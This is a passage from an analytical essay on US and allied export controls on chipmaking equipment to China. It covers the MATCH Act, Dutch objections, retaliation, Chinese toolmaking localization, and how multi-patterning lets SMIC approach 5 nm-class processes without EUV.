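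Chipmakers can also improve a scanner after they receive it. Multi-patterning works only if each exposure lines up closely with the one before. Better software and parts can improve this alignment, so a machine that was legal to export may become more useful for making advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS restricted software that unlocks such improvements. Fedasiuk and Torres call the restriction a speed bump, because Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own methods.

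Of the gaps in the restrictions, the one for parts affects EUV most directly. Ball testified that American and allied companies may still sell China some components of EUV machines, which could help it build its own. The United States has blocked exports to most Chinese toolmakers, but its allies have not. This matters, McGuire explains, because toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from several vendors. If an American company can't supply a pump or a power unit, a Japanese one often can.

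Finally, foreign engineers still maintain the machines. American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs after the October 2022 rules, but allied companies kept staff on site, including at SMIC and Huawei facilities, according to McGuire. He doubts that China could keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. CNAS expects that a servicing ban would significantly degrade the scanners within a year, based on one manufacturing expert's statement that they need attention from ASML about every six months.

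That forecast may be too optimistic. The American withdrawal is the closest test, and three years later McGuire reported that SMIC's most advanced fab was still running, adding capacity and improving its yields, which he credits to allied machines and maintenance. But ASML's engineers don't maintain American etching machines, so SMIC must have found another way to do that. Scanners may well be harder to maintain, since ASML has little competition and its machines need precise alignment. Still, the American precedent suggests that output would fall gradually while Chinese engineers learned to do ASML's work.

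### What the critics would restrict

Fedasiuk and Torres want BIS to control scanners by what they can do, using measurable properties such as wavelength, lens aperture, immersion and overlay. They argue that the present rules depend instead on the kind of chip or the buyer's declared use. This is only partly true, because American and Dutch rules already use overlay to separate newer immersion scanners from older ones. The proposed threshold would also cover older models that can make advanced chips, regardless of who in China wanted to buy them.

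A threshold gives companies a reason to design products that fall just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips. This is less of a problem for scanners if the weaker model is unsuitable for multi-patterning, but a serious one if the buyer can restore the missing performance later, so a threshold also needs controls on upgrades. Fedasiuk and Torres also expect some smuggling of scanners in pieces. They would control whole machines first and vital parts afterwards, because assembling a scanner is much harder than buying one.

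They also propose a presumption of denial for all of China, which would make the names of affiliates irrelevant, and an end to servicing any machine above the threshold. McGuire thinks BIS could restrict servicing without a new law. An existing rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids work on goods that have been part of an export violation. BIS could issue guidance presuming that every advanced Chinese fab has such goods, and then require a licence from anyone who repairs machines there.

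McGuire would restrict much more than scanners. One of his options is to stop sales to China of every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that advanced fabs use. Most fabs making chips at 90 nm or below use such tools, so this would also slow China's growth in ordinary chips. McGuire counts that as a benefit. He cites a projection that China will make 47 percent of the world's older chips by 2027, up from 34 percent in 2023, and fears that other countries will come to depend on China for them. Ball shares this worry but leaves the question to Congress. Preventing that dependence is a different aim from limiting AI, and allied companies would lose far more sales for it.

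The critics also differ on how hard to press the allies. Ball, CNAS, and Fedasiuk and Torres would start with diplomacy and keep the foreign direct product rule in reserve. McGuire would apply the rule to allies immediately and exempt each country once it matched the American controls. He compares this with the coalition that Washington assembled against Russia in 2022.

### The MATCH Act

Congress took up many of these ideas in April 2026. The House version is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), and the Senate's is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The details below come from both bills as introduced.

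Both versions cover all immersion DUV scanners, so neither uses the kind of threshold that Fedasiuk and Torres propose. The House text explicitly covers them regardless of overlay. Both versions also cover equipment that already needs a licence for all of China, along with several types of etching and deposition tools. These include tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join the stacked dies in high-bandwidth memory, so the bill affects memory as well as processors.

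American agencies can add other machines if China doesn't yet make comparable ones in large numbers. Under the Senate text's definitions, Chinese production is large enough if it could meet 75 percent of demand from China and the other countries of concern. A Chinese machine is comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's.

The controls on these machines would apply throughout China, except at existing fabs that foreign companies own and operate. Stricter controls would apply to "covered facilities", which include advanced Chinese fabs and sites belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Chinese toolmakers and several other companies. These facilities could not receive even ordinary equipment if it were subject to American law, and a single American part would make it so.

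American agencies would have 60 days to list the machines and facilities, and 150 days to get allies to adopt equivalent controls. They could extend the second deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. If the law were signed at the end of December 2026, the second deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the full extension. That would leave Chinese companies some time to stockpile. To get the extension, the agencies would have to report to Congress on what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

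If an ally missed the deadline, Washington would assert its own jurisdiction over the machines. It could control a scanner directly or forbid the use of essential American components in it. Fedasiuk and Torres cite Cymer, the Californian company that makes light sources for ASML's scanners, as an example of a supplier of such components. The House and Senate versions differ most on what would then happen to servicing.

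| If an ally misses the deadline | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of covered machines from that country | United States refuses licences for all of China | Same |
| Repairs at covered facilities | United States refuses licences for all equipment within its legal reach, whichever country supplied it | United States refuses licences only for equipment that is also under that ally's jurisdiction |
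| What officials must certify first | Nothing beyond a list of the allies that have not complied | That diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm national security |
| Expiry of the law | After five years | No expiry date |

If Japan complied and the Netherlands did not, the House text would also apply the new American servicing ban to Japanese equipment at SMIC, although officials could later lift it for items from Japan. The Senate text would apply the ban only to equipment under Dutch jurisdiction. Both versions would stop servicing of Dutch immersion scanners throughout China, because they define a countrywide control to include repairs. That is broader than a ban limited to SMIC and Huawei, and it would affect Chinese factories that make only ordinary chips.

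The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version of the MATCH Act on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Congressional leaders later added the act to the annual defence authorization bill. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. The text presses allies to stop servicing equipment in Chinese fabs, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). That description would fit either of the April versions.

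The bill had not become law by December 9. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the package includes the MATCH Act, a measure against chip smuggling, and another that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

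### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government has tried to stop the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary", given the rules already in place, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma left for Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the cabinet maintains the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies may export.

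The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another, according to IO+. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had made a similar point in Beijing on November 25, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online. The outlet is run by the Chinese state, but its account fits what Berendsen's colleagues said elsewhere.

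The objection is partly financial. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, according to ABC News. In October, IO+ put the figure at up to $9 billion, nearly as much as ASML earned in China in 2025. But Morningstar added that demand elsewhere was strong enough for ASML to redirect most of those sales. Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron might not find other buyers so easily.

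The objection about who decides is harder to answer, because the EUV ban itself depends on Dutch cooperation. The Dutch government refuses the export licences and knows which companies want to buy the machines. If it resents American pressure, it may be slower to share that knowledge or to restrict EUV parts. Japan's consent matters too, because if the Netherlands restricted immersion scanners and Japan did not, Nikon could replace some of ASML's sales.

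None of the Dutch or European statements above included a threat to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. Such a threat would be hard to carry out because the machines contain American technology, so the United States could try to block the sales. The more realistic danger is slow or grudging cooperation on the next restriction, which would be a serious setback if the gap in EUV parts is as important as Ball thinks.

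The American reply is that patient negotiation has already failed. McGuire told Congress that years of talks had left large differences between American and allied controls. In the meantime, as Ball complained, American toolmakers lost business to foreign competitors while China got similar machines anyway. CNAS acknowledges that allied toolmakers would bear the losses while American chip and AI companies gained from weaker Chinese competition, but it argues that the allies should accept this because American leadership in AI benefits them too. The Dutch government might reasonably ask for a more definite benefit. The Senate text endorses "positive incentives" for allies but doesn't specify any.

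Some American supporters of tighter controls doubt that the bill should be so broad. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said in early December that it needed changes and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+. Unlike the EUV ban, a ban on older scanners would take away existing business, possibly without Dutch consent. Its supporters therefore need to show that it would reduce China's chip production enough to justify the damage.

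### Chinese retaliation

Beijing condemned the plan to put the measures in the defence bill as soon as it became public in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The State Council had already issued regulations on April 7 that permit countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own territory and harm Chinese interests, according to People's Daily Online. CNAS considers retaliation inevitable, and Fedasiuk and Torres consider it likely.

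Rare earths are China's most obvious source of leverage. These metals go into magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machinery, and China refines most of the world's supply. Ball told the subcommittee that China's export controls on refined rare earths and magnets showed it was willing to exploit other countries' dependence on cheap but essential goods. He feared that China could one day do the same with ordinary chips. That is an argument for restricting older machines, even though doing so may provoke retaliation.

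The trade agreement of late 2025 suggests that the threat works. Beijing suspended its newest rare earth controls when Washington suspended the rule on affiliates, so Chinese pressure helped reopen the first gap the critics want to close.

The MATCH Act would make a similar bargain harder. That might discourage China from retaliating, as ChinaTalk suggested limits written into law could do. If China retaliated anyway, Washington would have no easy way to end the dispute. The Dutch would be even worse off, because they could face Chinese retaliation for controls they had opposed. If they adopted those controls and then lifted them under pressure, both the House and Senate texts would require Washington to reimpose its own controls.

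## Whether restrictions speed up China's own toolmaking

Besides retaliating, China can respond to tool controls by building the machines itself. ASML's managers warn that the MATCH Act would speed this up, and many Chinese commentators say the existing controls already have. If so, a wider ban might reduce Chinese chip production for a few years but leave ASML with a competitor it would not otherwise have had. The same objection applies to the EUV ban.

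People who argue that restrictions speed up China's toolmaking want different policies. ASML accepts the EUV ban but opposes a ban on immersion DUV scanners, while some analysts would loosen controls on most chipmaking equipment. Chinese commentators mostly use the argument to claim that the whole American effort is failing.

### How a ban could help Chinese toolmakers

In May 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, compared a country under export controls to a person left in a desert without food. According to Global Times, he asked Reuters, "How long does it take you to make your own garden?"

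Much of the difficulty in toolmaking comes after the prototype. A company can build a machine in its own laboratory, but it finds many of the faults only when the machine runs day and night on a real production line, where they spoil the fab's wafers and delay its output. A fab that can buy a proven foreign machine has no good reason to accept those losses, so the local toolmaker gets neither the sale nor the data it needs to improve. If a ban makes the foreign machine unavailable, the fab has to help debug the local one, and its orders pay for the next version.

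Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell describe such a change in *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They write that Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the results were disappointing because foreign chips were generally better. Chinese toolmakers also had trouble finding customers despite years of state support. After 2022, Chinese companies had to plan for losing their foreign suppliers altogether, which gave them their own reason to cooperate.

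Fear of a ban can have this effect before any ban exists. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, the Chinese flash memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production. The campaign occupied more than 800 people full-time at YMTC and its suppliers, and led to partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Gregory Allen, the analyst quoted earlier, describes the campaign in CSIS's late-2024 paper *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He traces the fear behind it to April 2018, when Washington stopped American companies from selling chips to the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE.

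The argument depends on Chinese fabs choosing their own machines, but Beijing can create a protected market even without US restrictions. It did so for AI chips when it rationed imports of the H200. Shivakumar and colleagues at CSIS mention reports that the Chinese government has told companies to buy domestic chips and equipment even when foreign products are more advanced.

Beijing has not done this with scanners. Chinese companies bought about $13 billion of DUV scanners in 2024 and 2025, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026), presumably because no Chinese scanner could replace them. ASML's sales keep Chinese scanner makers short of customers only while Beijing allows those sales, and it will probably allow fewer once a Chinese machine is good enough to protect.

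### Where ASML draws the line

ASML CEO Fouquet said in an interview reported on December 2 that export controls should protect the most advanced technology without shutting a country out of the global supply chain, according to the Chinese technology outlet 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). He said that ASML had held nearly 100 percent of China's lithography market for almost 30 years. He thinks ASML can preserve both the technological gap and its business by selling China machines more than a decade behind the frontier. The article also cites documents that list 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired ones, with none in mainland China.

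Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, had similarly told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, Zhang reported. According to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026), he also said that the act targeted technology that was already 11 years old, and that it might lead Chinese companies to illegally copy Western machines sooner.

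Dassen found it odd to ban such old machines when China already imports considerable quantities of 3 nm and 4 nm chips. Supporters of the act can answer, as Thompson might, that Washington can limit or stop future chip sales but can't stop a Chinese fab from using a scanner it already owns.

ASML distinguishes between EUV machines, which it has never sold in China, and DUV machines, which earn it billions there, so its advice deserves some suspicion. But the incentive argument does support a distinction of this kind. A DUV ban would remove ASML as a competitor to Chinese companies developing immersion scanners, while those developing EUV machines already face no competition from ASML in China.

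### Triolo's case for loosening the controls

In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, Paul Triolo objects to much more than the MATCH Act. Triolo, who leads the China practice at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues that every Chinese fab that can't get foreign tools becomes a "technology incubator" for Chinese toolmakers, and that the best of these toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China too.

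Triolo is most critical of the controls on memory. He writes that memory is easier to make than processors and doesn't need the most advanced lithography, so Chinese memory fabs already use domestic tools. Toolmakers can then apply what they learn there to machines for making processors. He would lift all the controls on memory and on the equipment for making it. For processors, he would move the definition of an advanced node from 16/14 nm to 3 or 2 nm, where the leading companies now compete.

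These proposals do not fit easily with the EUV ban. Chipmakers use EUV machines for both 5 nm and 3 nm processors, so a new threshold would not settle whether a Chinese fab could buy an EUV machine for 5 nm production. Ending all controls on memory equipment would, taken literally, also let CXMT buy an EUV machine, which could presumably print processors too.

Triolo's complaint that nobody has measured the benefits of the controls is stronger. He says Washington did no cost-benefit analysis before issuing the October 2022 rules, and that supporters of the rules can't say exactly what China would have achieved without them. But this also weakens his own case, because he can't say how many Chinese tools would exist without the rules.

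Chinese commentators express fewer doubts. 王 (2026) wrote in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, that export controls would not eliminate demand for chips in China, and that shortages would only make self-reliance more urgent. The industry analyst Ma Jihua told Zhang that the restrictions had not stopped Chinese companies from replacing foreign equipment or improving their production of older chips.

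Both commentators also concede that the controls hurt in the short term. Beijing has condemned the MATCH Act and is preparing countermeasures, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected the act to help its toolmakers at little cost to its fabs. It seems more likely that Beijing wants access to ASML's scanners until Chinese ones are ready.

### Lost sales and research

Critics of the controls argue that they reduce revenue and research at Western toolmakers as well as at Nvidia. Triolo cites an April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found export controls were costly for the American firms whose technology they were meant to protect.

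Foreign toolmakers' sales up to 2024 show little sign that restrictions have sped up China's own toolmaking. Allen's CSIS paper finds that the combined sales of the three largest American suppliers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and the big Japanese suppliers also did better in China than elsewhere.

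American toolmakers' profit margins rose in the first two years after the October 2022 rules, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024). They also saw no squeeze on research spending, although two members of Congress from California had warned that some companies risked a "death spiral". Lam lost what was perhaps its largest customer, a Chinese maker of flash memory, and recovered within a year. Applied Materials estimated that the rules kept it out of more than 10 percent of the Chinese market, but it still grew faster than the industry in 2023.

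One reason is that toolmakers can often sell the same machine elsewhere. Dassen told investment analysts in July 2024 that ASML bases its forecasts on worldwide demand for wafers, and that it doesn't matter which country produces them. That was fair for advanced chips, since someone outside China will make the ones SMIC can't. It applies less well to older chips, because foreign companies are wary of building fabs that would compete with China's.

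Stockpiling also inflated the figures, so the years after 2024 are a better test. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 49 percent in the first half of 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, according to HardverFokusz.hu. That is higher than the share given earlier because it excludes servicing. ASML still reported strong results in October 2026, helped by chipmakers expanding to meet demand for AI. The loss of Chinese orders doesn't seem to threaten ASML's research for now, though it would matter more if the AI boom ended.

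Chinese customers of American toolmakers can often switch to a Japanese or Chinese supplier, a problem ASML has largely avoided. Shivakumar and colleagues cite an earlier CSIS study in which American companies said their sales in China were still growing, but significantly less than they would have if customers had not been designing out American equipment. Allen's sources told him that some customers wanted no American citizens in the supply chain and no shipments from the United States.

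Manufacturers have responded by moving work abroad. Allen compared the three American companies' equipment sales in China with all exports of such equipment from the United States to China. The sales were 1.6 times the exports in 2021 and 3.1 times by 2024. American factories and their workers therefore lost some work even while the companies prospered.

The EUV ban has none of these side effects, because ASML has no competitor to which a Chinese customer could turn.

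### The warning about servicing

The pseudonymous essay *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, November 2026) makes an unusual version of the incentive argument, opposing the MATCH Act in order to keep advanced lithography out of China. The author claims 30 years of experience in lithography, but readers can't check this or know whom the author works for, so the essay is worth considering for its reasoning and not as testimony.

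It argues that continued sales of some immersion scanners will keep every rival out of Chinese fabs. Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, the author writes, but Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs because the company that controls the specification controls the market. A Chinese start-up with a worse machine would have even less chance. The author concludes that time favors Washington, since the chips China makes with its present scanners will meanwhile become obsolete.

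The author argues that a servicing ban would give up that advantage. ASML would have to stop servicing about 350 immersion scanners in China, worth more than $25 billion. Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker, could then maintain them and take them apart to learn how they work. The author is even more concerned about the data the machines generate, which ASML uses to develop its scanners and the fabs can't see. The author argues that a Chinese company with access to this data could build one of the banned machines.

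Fouquet agrees with part of this. According to 王, he said at a Semafor event in November that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, someone else would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to other toolmakers, and the fabs kept running. The American withdrawal of 2022 supports him, at least for machines other than scanners. ASML's engineers also learn how customers use the machines, and ASML would lose that knowledge if they left. Triolo says American companies already no longer know much of what happens inside Chinese fabs because they withdrew.

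The claim that sales keep rivals out is weaker. Nikon's experience shows what happens when fabs can choose freely, but Chinese fabs may have to buy what Beijing wants them to. Sales also help Chinese toolmakers learn. Patel and colleagues report that fabs often install a Chinese machine next to a Western one and run the same experiments on both, so the Chinese company can calibrate its machine against the better one. Before October 2022, some Western toolmakers even did research on advanced production processes for Chinese clients, according to Allen's industry sources.

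It is uncertain whether abandoned scanners would teach Chinese engineers much more. If the fabs can't read the machine data now, ASML's departure would not by itself change that. Engineers would have to get past whatever hides the data, then build lenses and stages as good as the ones that produced it. The scanners would also stop receiving ASML's parts, so many would probably work less well over time.

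Still, ASML's regular presence must make it harder to dismantle a machine unnoticed, and supporters of a servicing ban have said little about this drawback. A government that shared the author's worry could restrict new scanners while letting ASML maintain the old ones. But it would give up the quickest way to reduce Chinese production, a serious loss for anyone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive.

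### Chinese market shares by type of machine

The CSIS papers differ on how much weight to give the controls. Allen stresses that China's goals and subsidies came before the controls, and he sees no simple relationship between controls and progress. Shivakumar and colleagues write that the controls "galvanized" Chinese governments and companies. Much of the difference comes from the figures each had.

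| Equipment | Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All types, before the controls tightened | 10–15% | Shivakumar and colleagues, CSIS |
| All types, 2023 | 9.6%, or 15% by another estimate | Allen, CSIS |
| All types, 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar and colleagues, CSIS |
| All types, 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar and colleagues, CSIS |
| Etching and thin-film deposition, latest | 40% | Shivakumar and colleagues, CSIS |
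| Lithography | Close to zero, if ASML's share is near 100% | Fouquet, in 驱动之家 |

The jump between 2023 and 2024 is probably too large to be real. If China's purchases from foreign suppliers did not fall, Chinese toolmakers' sales would have had to triple in one year to raise their share from 9.6 to 25 percent. Even if their share started at 15 percent, their sales would have had to nearly double. The papers' figures probably cover different things. The rise from 25 to 35 percent is easier to believe, although part of it may reflect weaker demand for foreign machines after the stockpiling of 2024.

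Shivakumar and colleagues also say that the 2025 figure beat a 30 percent target in Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan. But the plan's technical roadmap, as quoted by Allen, set that target for equipment to make chips at 20 to 14 nm. The 35 percent covers all equipment, and Shivakumar and colleagues think the recent gains probably came from machines for older chips. For example, the Chinese toolmaker Naura reportedly supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. So China has replaced a lot of foreign equipment, but perhaps not much of the 20 to 14 nm equipment that the target covered.

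This also complicates the claim that controls caused the gains. Most Chinese fabs could still legally buy foreign machines for older chips, so a ban can't have forced them to switch. They may have switched because they feared a future ban, because the government ordered them to, or because the Chinese product was better. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected AMEC, a Shanghai company, to win much of the market for simpler etching machines whatever the West restricted, because Beijing subsidises Chinese toolmakers and makes fabs buy from them.

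### Why no comparison settles it

The effect of the controls is the difference between Chinese toolmaking today and what it would have been without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so analysts have to use substitutes.

Allen found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese equipment companies had grown very rapidly since 2015, but that the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021, just as the controls became much stricter. He suggests that the new rules may have deprived Chinese toolmakers of foreign parts and expertise, or that fabs had bought so many foreign machines in advance that they needed fewer Chinese ones for a while. His data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and SMEE, a Shanghai company that makes lithography machines.

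The "before" period also has no clear end. YMTC was already preparing for controls in 2019. China was subsidizing toolmakers before 2022 too. Its national chip fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021. A rise in localization after 2022 might be a delayed result of any of these.

Comparing types of machine doesn't help much either. China has made more progress in etching and deposition than in EUV, where the ban is oldest and most complete. That is evidence against bans being the main cause of localization, but EUV machines are also far harder to build. The American investment firm Bernstein, whose analysis Allen cites, found that technical and market complexity predicted China's progress better than export controls did. ASML could sell older, dry DUV scanners in China without a licence for the machine type, and Chinese companies still won almost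 none of that market. This fits equally well with ASML's view that sales keep rivals out and with the view that scanners are just hard to build.

China has localized production in other industries without any export controls. The United States never restricted exports of the equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and came to buy more than 95 percent of its parts locally, from suppliers that now also serve its Chinese competitors. These cases refute the idea that open trade reliably keeps China dependent, but controls may still speed up localization, since a ban might have made China move even faster.

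The best available comparison might be between two Chinese memory makers, YMTC, which is on the Entity List, and CXMT, which was not as of late 2025. If YMTC had replaced foreign machines much faster than CXMT since its listing, that would be decent evidence for Triolo's "incubator" argument. But the comparison is imperfect, because the companies make different kinds of memory and CXMT has had strong reason to expect to be listed next.

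Allen agrees that the controls made Chinese companies and officials more eager to replace foreign machines. He adds that eagerness isn't enough, because controls can also cut toolmakers off from the parts, training and foreign engineers they need. Whether controls speed up China's toolmaking depends on which effect is stronger for a given machine.

### The balance for EUV

The EUV ban probably did little to increase China's desire to build its own machines. The 2015 roadmap already called for Chinese immersion scanners before 2025 and Chinese EUV machines before 2030. That was nearly four years before the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping an EUV machine to SMIC. The ban may still have made the project more urgent and attracted more money to it.

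Allen argues that no American policy, including lifting the ban, could now persuade China to give up on making its own chip equipment. He thinks that if Washington offered to sell Beijing nuclear submarines, it would buy as many as it could, copy them as fast as possible and keep funding its own shipyards. He admits the example is extreme, but the reasoning applies quite well to EUV. A Chinese fab with an ASML machine would gain not only chips but also a working model to study and engineers who knew how to run it.

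Chinese companies already have hundreds of immersion DUV scanners to study, so a ban on new ones would increase demand for a Chinese version without hiding the design. The EUV ban also guarantees demand for a Chinese machine, but it prevents Chinese companies from buying an original to study. ASML's position is therefore more consistent than it first appears, although it is also profitable.

The same reasoning makes the sale of EUV components hard to defend. Writing for CSIS, Allen warns that "half measures incur nearly all of the costs" while bringing few of the benefits. If, as Ball testified, American and allied companies are still allowed to sell parts of EUV machines to China, a Chinese toolmaker has foreign help in building the machine and a captive customer for it.

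## How far China can go without EUV

If Chinese fabs could make competitive AI chips with immersion DUV scanners alone, the EUV ban would do little beyond guaranteeing demand for Chinese toolmakers. Some analysts describe SMIC as stuck at 7 nm, while others call its newest process 5 nm class. Node names are only labels, so the same chip can fit both descriptions. Measurements by laboratories that cut open Huawei's phone processors are better evidence.

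### What a scanner can print in one exposure

The Rayleigh criterion gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch of parallel lines is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of one line or gap. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else a chipmaker can do to sharpen the image, such as controlling the angle at which light strikes the mask that carries the pattern, as ASML's *Pushing k1 further* explains. ASML gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25.

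An immersion DUV scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and has a numerical aperture of 1.35. The smallest half-pitch it can print in a single exposure is a quarter of the wavelength divided by the aperture, or 35.7 nm. The finest possible pitch is twice that, about 71 nm, though in practice fabs manage about 76 nm.

A standard EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and has a numerical aperture of 0.33, which limits the half-pitch to 10.2 nm. Chipmakers stay well above that limit, partly because random variation in the exposure spoils very fine patterns. At a less demanding k1 of 0.4, the half-pitch is 16.4 nm and the pitch about 33 nm.

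The tightest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nm. An EUV machine could print them in roughly one exposure, but an immersion scanner can't print lines even half as dense in a single exposure.

### How multi-patterning works

The simplest way around the limit is to repeat the cycle of printing and etching. To make lines with a 40 nm pitch, the fab prints every second line, 80 nm apart, and etches those lines into a hard layer on the wafer. It then coats the wafer with fresh light-sensitive film, prints the missing lines in between, and etches again. The difficulty is overlay, the alignment of one exposure with another. If each line and gap should be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 nm and 24 nm. Larger errors can cause short circuits.

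Self-aligned double patterning avoids most of this problem because a single exposure sets the position of all the lines:

1. The fab prints temporary lines, known as mandrels, 80 nm apart.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over the whole surface, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, which leaves an upright strip, or spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
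4. It removes the mandrels. Each has left two spacers behind, so the lines are now 40 nm apart.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the last three steps, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second set. Lines that started 80 nm apart end up 20 nm apart.

SMIC needs both double and quadruple patterning. Double patterning can't produce a 32.5 nm pitch, because the mandrels would have to be 65 nm apart, which is too fine for one immersion exposure. With quadruple patterning, the mandrels can be 130 nm apart. The next two layers of wiring have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which double patterning can just achieve.

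Spacers form long continuous lines, but a circuit needs short separate wires, so the fab still needs the scanner for further exposures to cut the lines. Each cut must line up with wires only about 20 nm wide. Small errors in the thickness of the film also make the wires uneven in width. Afzal Ahmad and Andrew Wagner took apart a Huawei processor for SemiAnalysis and report in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026) that its finest wires alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm.

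In a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They count more than 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm chip and say that the steps for the dozen or so most critical layers must be doubled or quadrupled. Doubling 12 steps out of 80 adds 15 percent to the total, and quadrupling them adds 45 percent, so the estimate looks somewhat high unless it leaves out the easy layers that dry scanners can print.

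Multi-patterning also adds many rounds of deposition and etching. Chinese toolmakers have their largest market shares in machines for those two steps, so they can supply much of the additional equipment, but they can't yet supply the scanners.

### Why large dies suffer most

Every additional step is another chance for a particle or a faulty edge to ruin a die. A simple formula relates the yield to the size of the die:

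Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the share of dies that work, A is the area of a die, and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area, where a fatal defect is one that ruins a die on its own. The formula assumes that these defects fall at random. Defects from separate steps add up, so a longer process has a higher D unless each step is cleaner.

The processor die in Huawei's recent Ascend AI chips measures about 665 mm², or 6.65 cm². With 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is exp(−0.665), or 51 percent. With 0.3 defects per cm², it is exp(−1.995), or 14 percent. The phone processor that Ahmad and Wagner studied measures about 140 mm², so the same defect densities reduce its yield much less.

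| Die | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 140 mm² | 87% | 66% |
| AI processor, 665 mm² | 51% | 14% |

Tripling the defect density cuts the output of working phone chips by about a quarter and that of AI chips by nearly three-quarters. A foundry can therefore supply millions of phone processors using a process that is still very wasteful for AI chips. Actual losses are smaller, because defects tend to cluster and because designers give AI chips spare cores, so a die with one broken core can still be sold. But AI chips still lose more of their output than phone chips do, so SMIC's success with phone chips is weak evidence that it can make AI chips cheaply.

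### SMIC's processes since 2022

Until American rules cut it off in late 2020, Huawei had access to better manufacturing than it has now. Ahmad and Wagner note that it was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, one of the first for N5, TSMC's 5 nm process.

SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022, made with a process called N+1. Its successor, N+2, appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor in a new Huawei phone. N+2 is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TSMC had introduced its 7 nm process in 2018, as Lapedus notes in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*. Huawei then used N+2 for two more generations of phone chips and for its X90 laptop processor, which Wccftech describes as a 7 nm part.

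The next process, N+3, first appeared in the Kirin 9030, which went into the Mate 80 phones of November 2025. Observers disagreed about whether the chip was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. TechInsights, a Canadian chip-analysis firm, identified the process as N+3. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* reports a meaningful gain in density over N+2, but finds N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The firm's later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm-class process.

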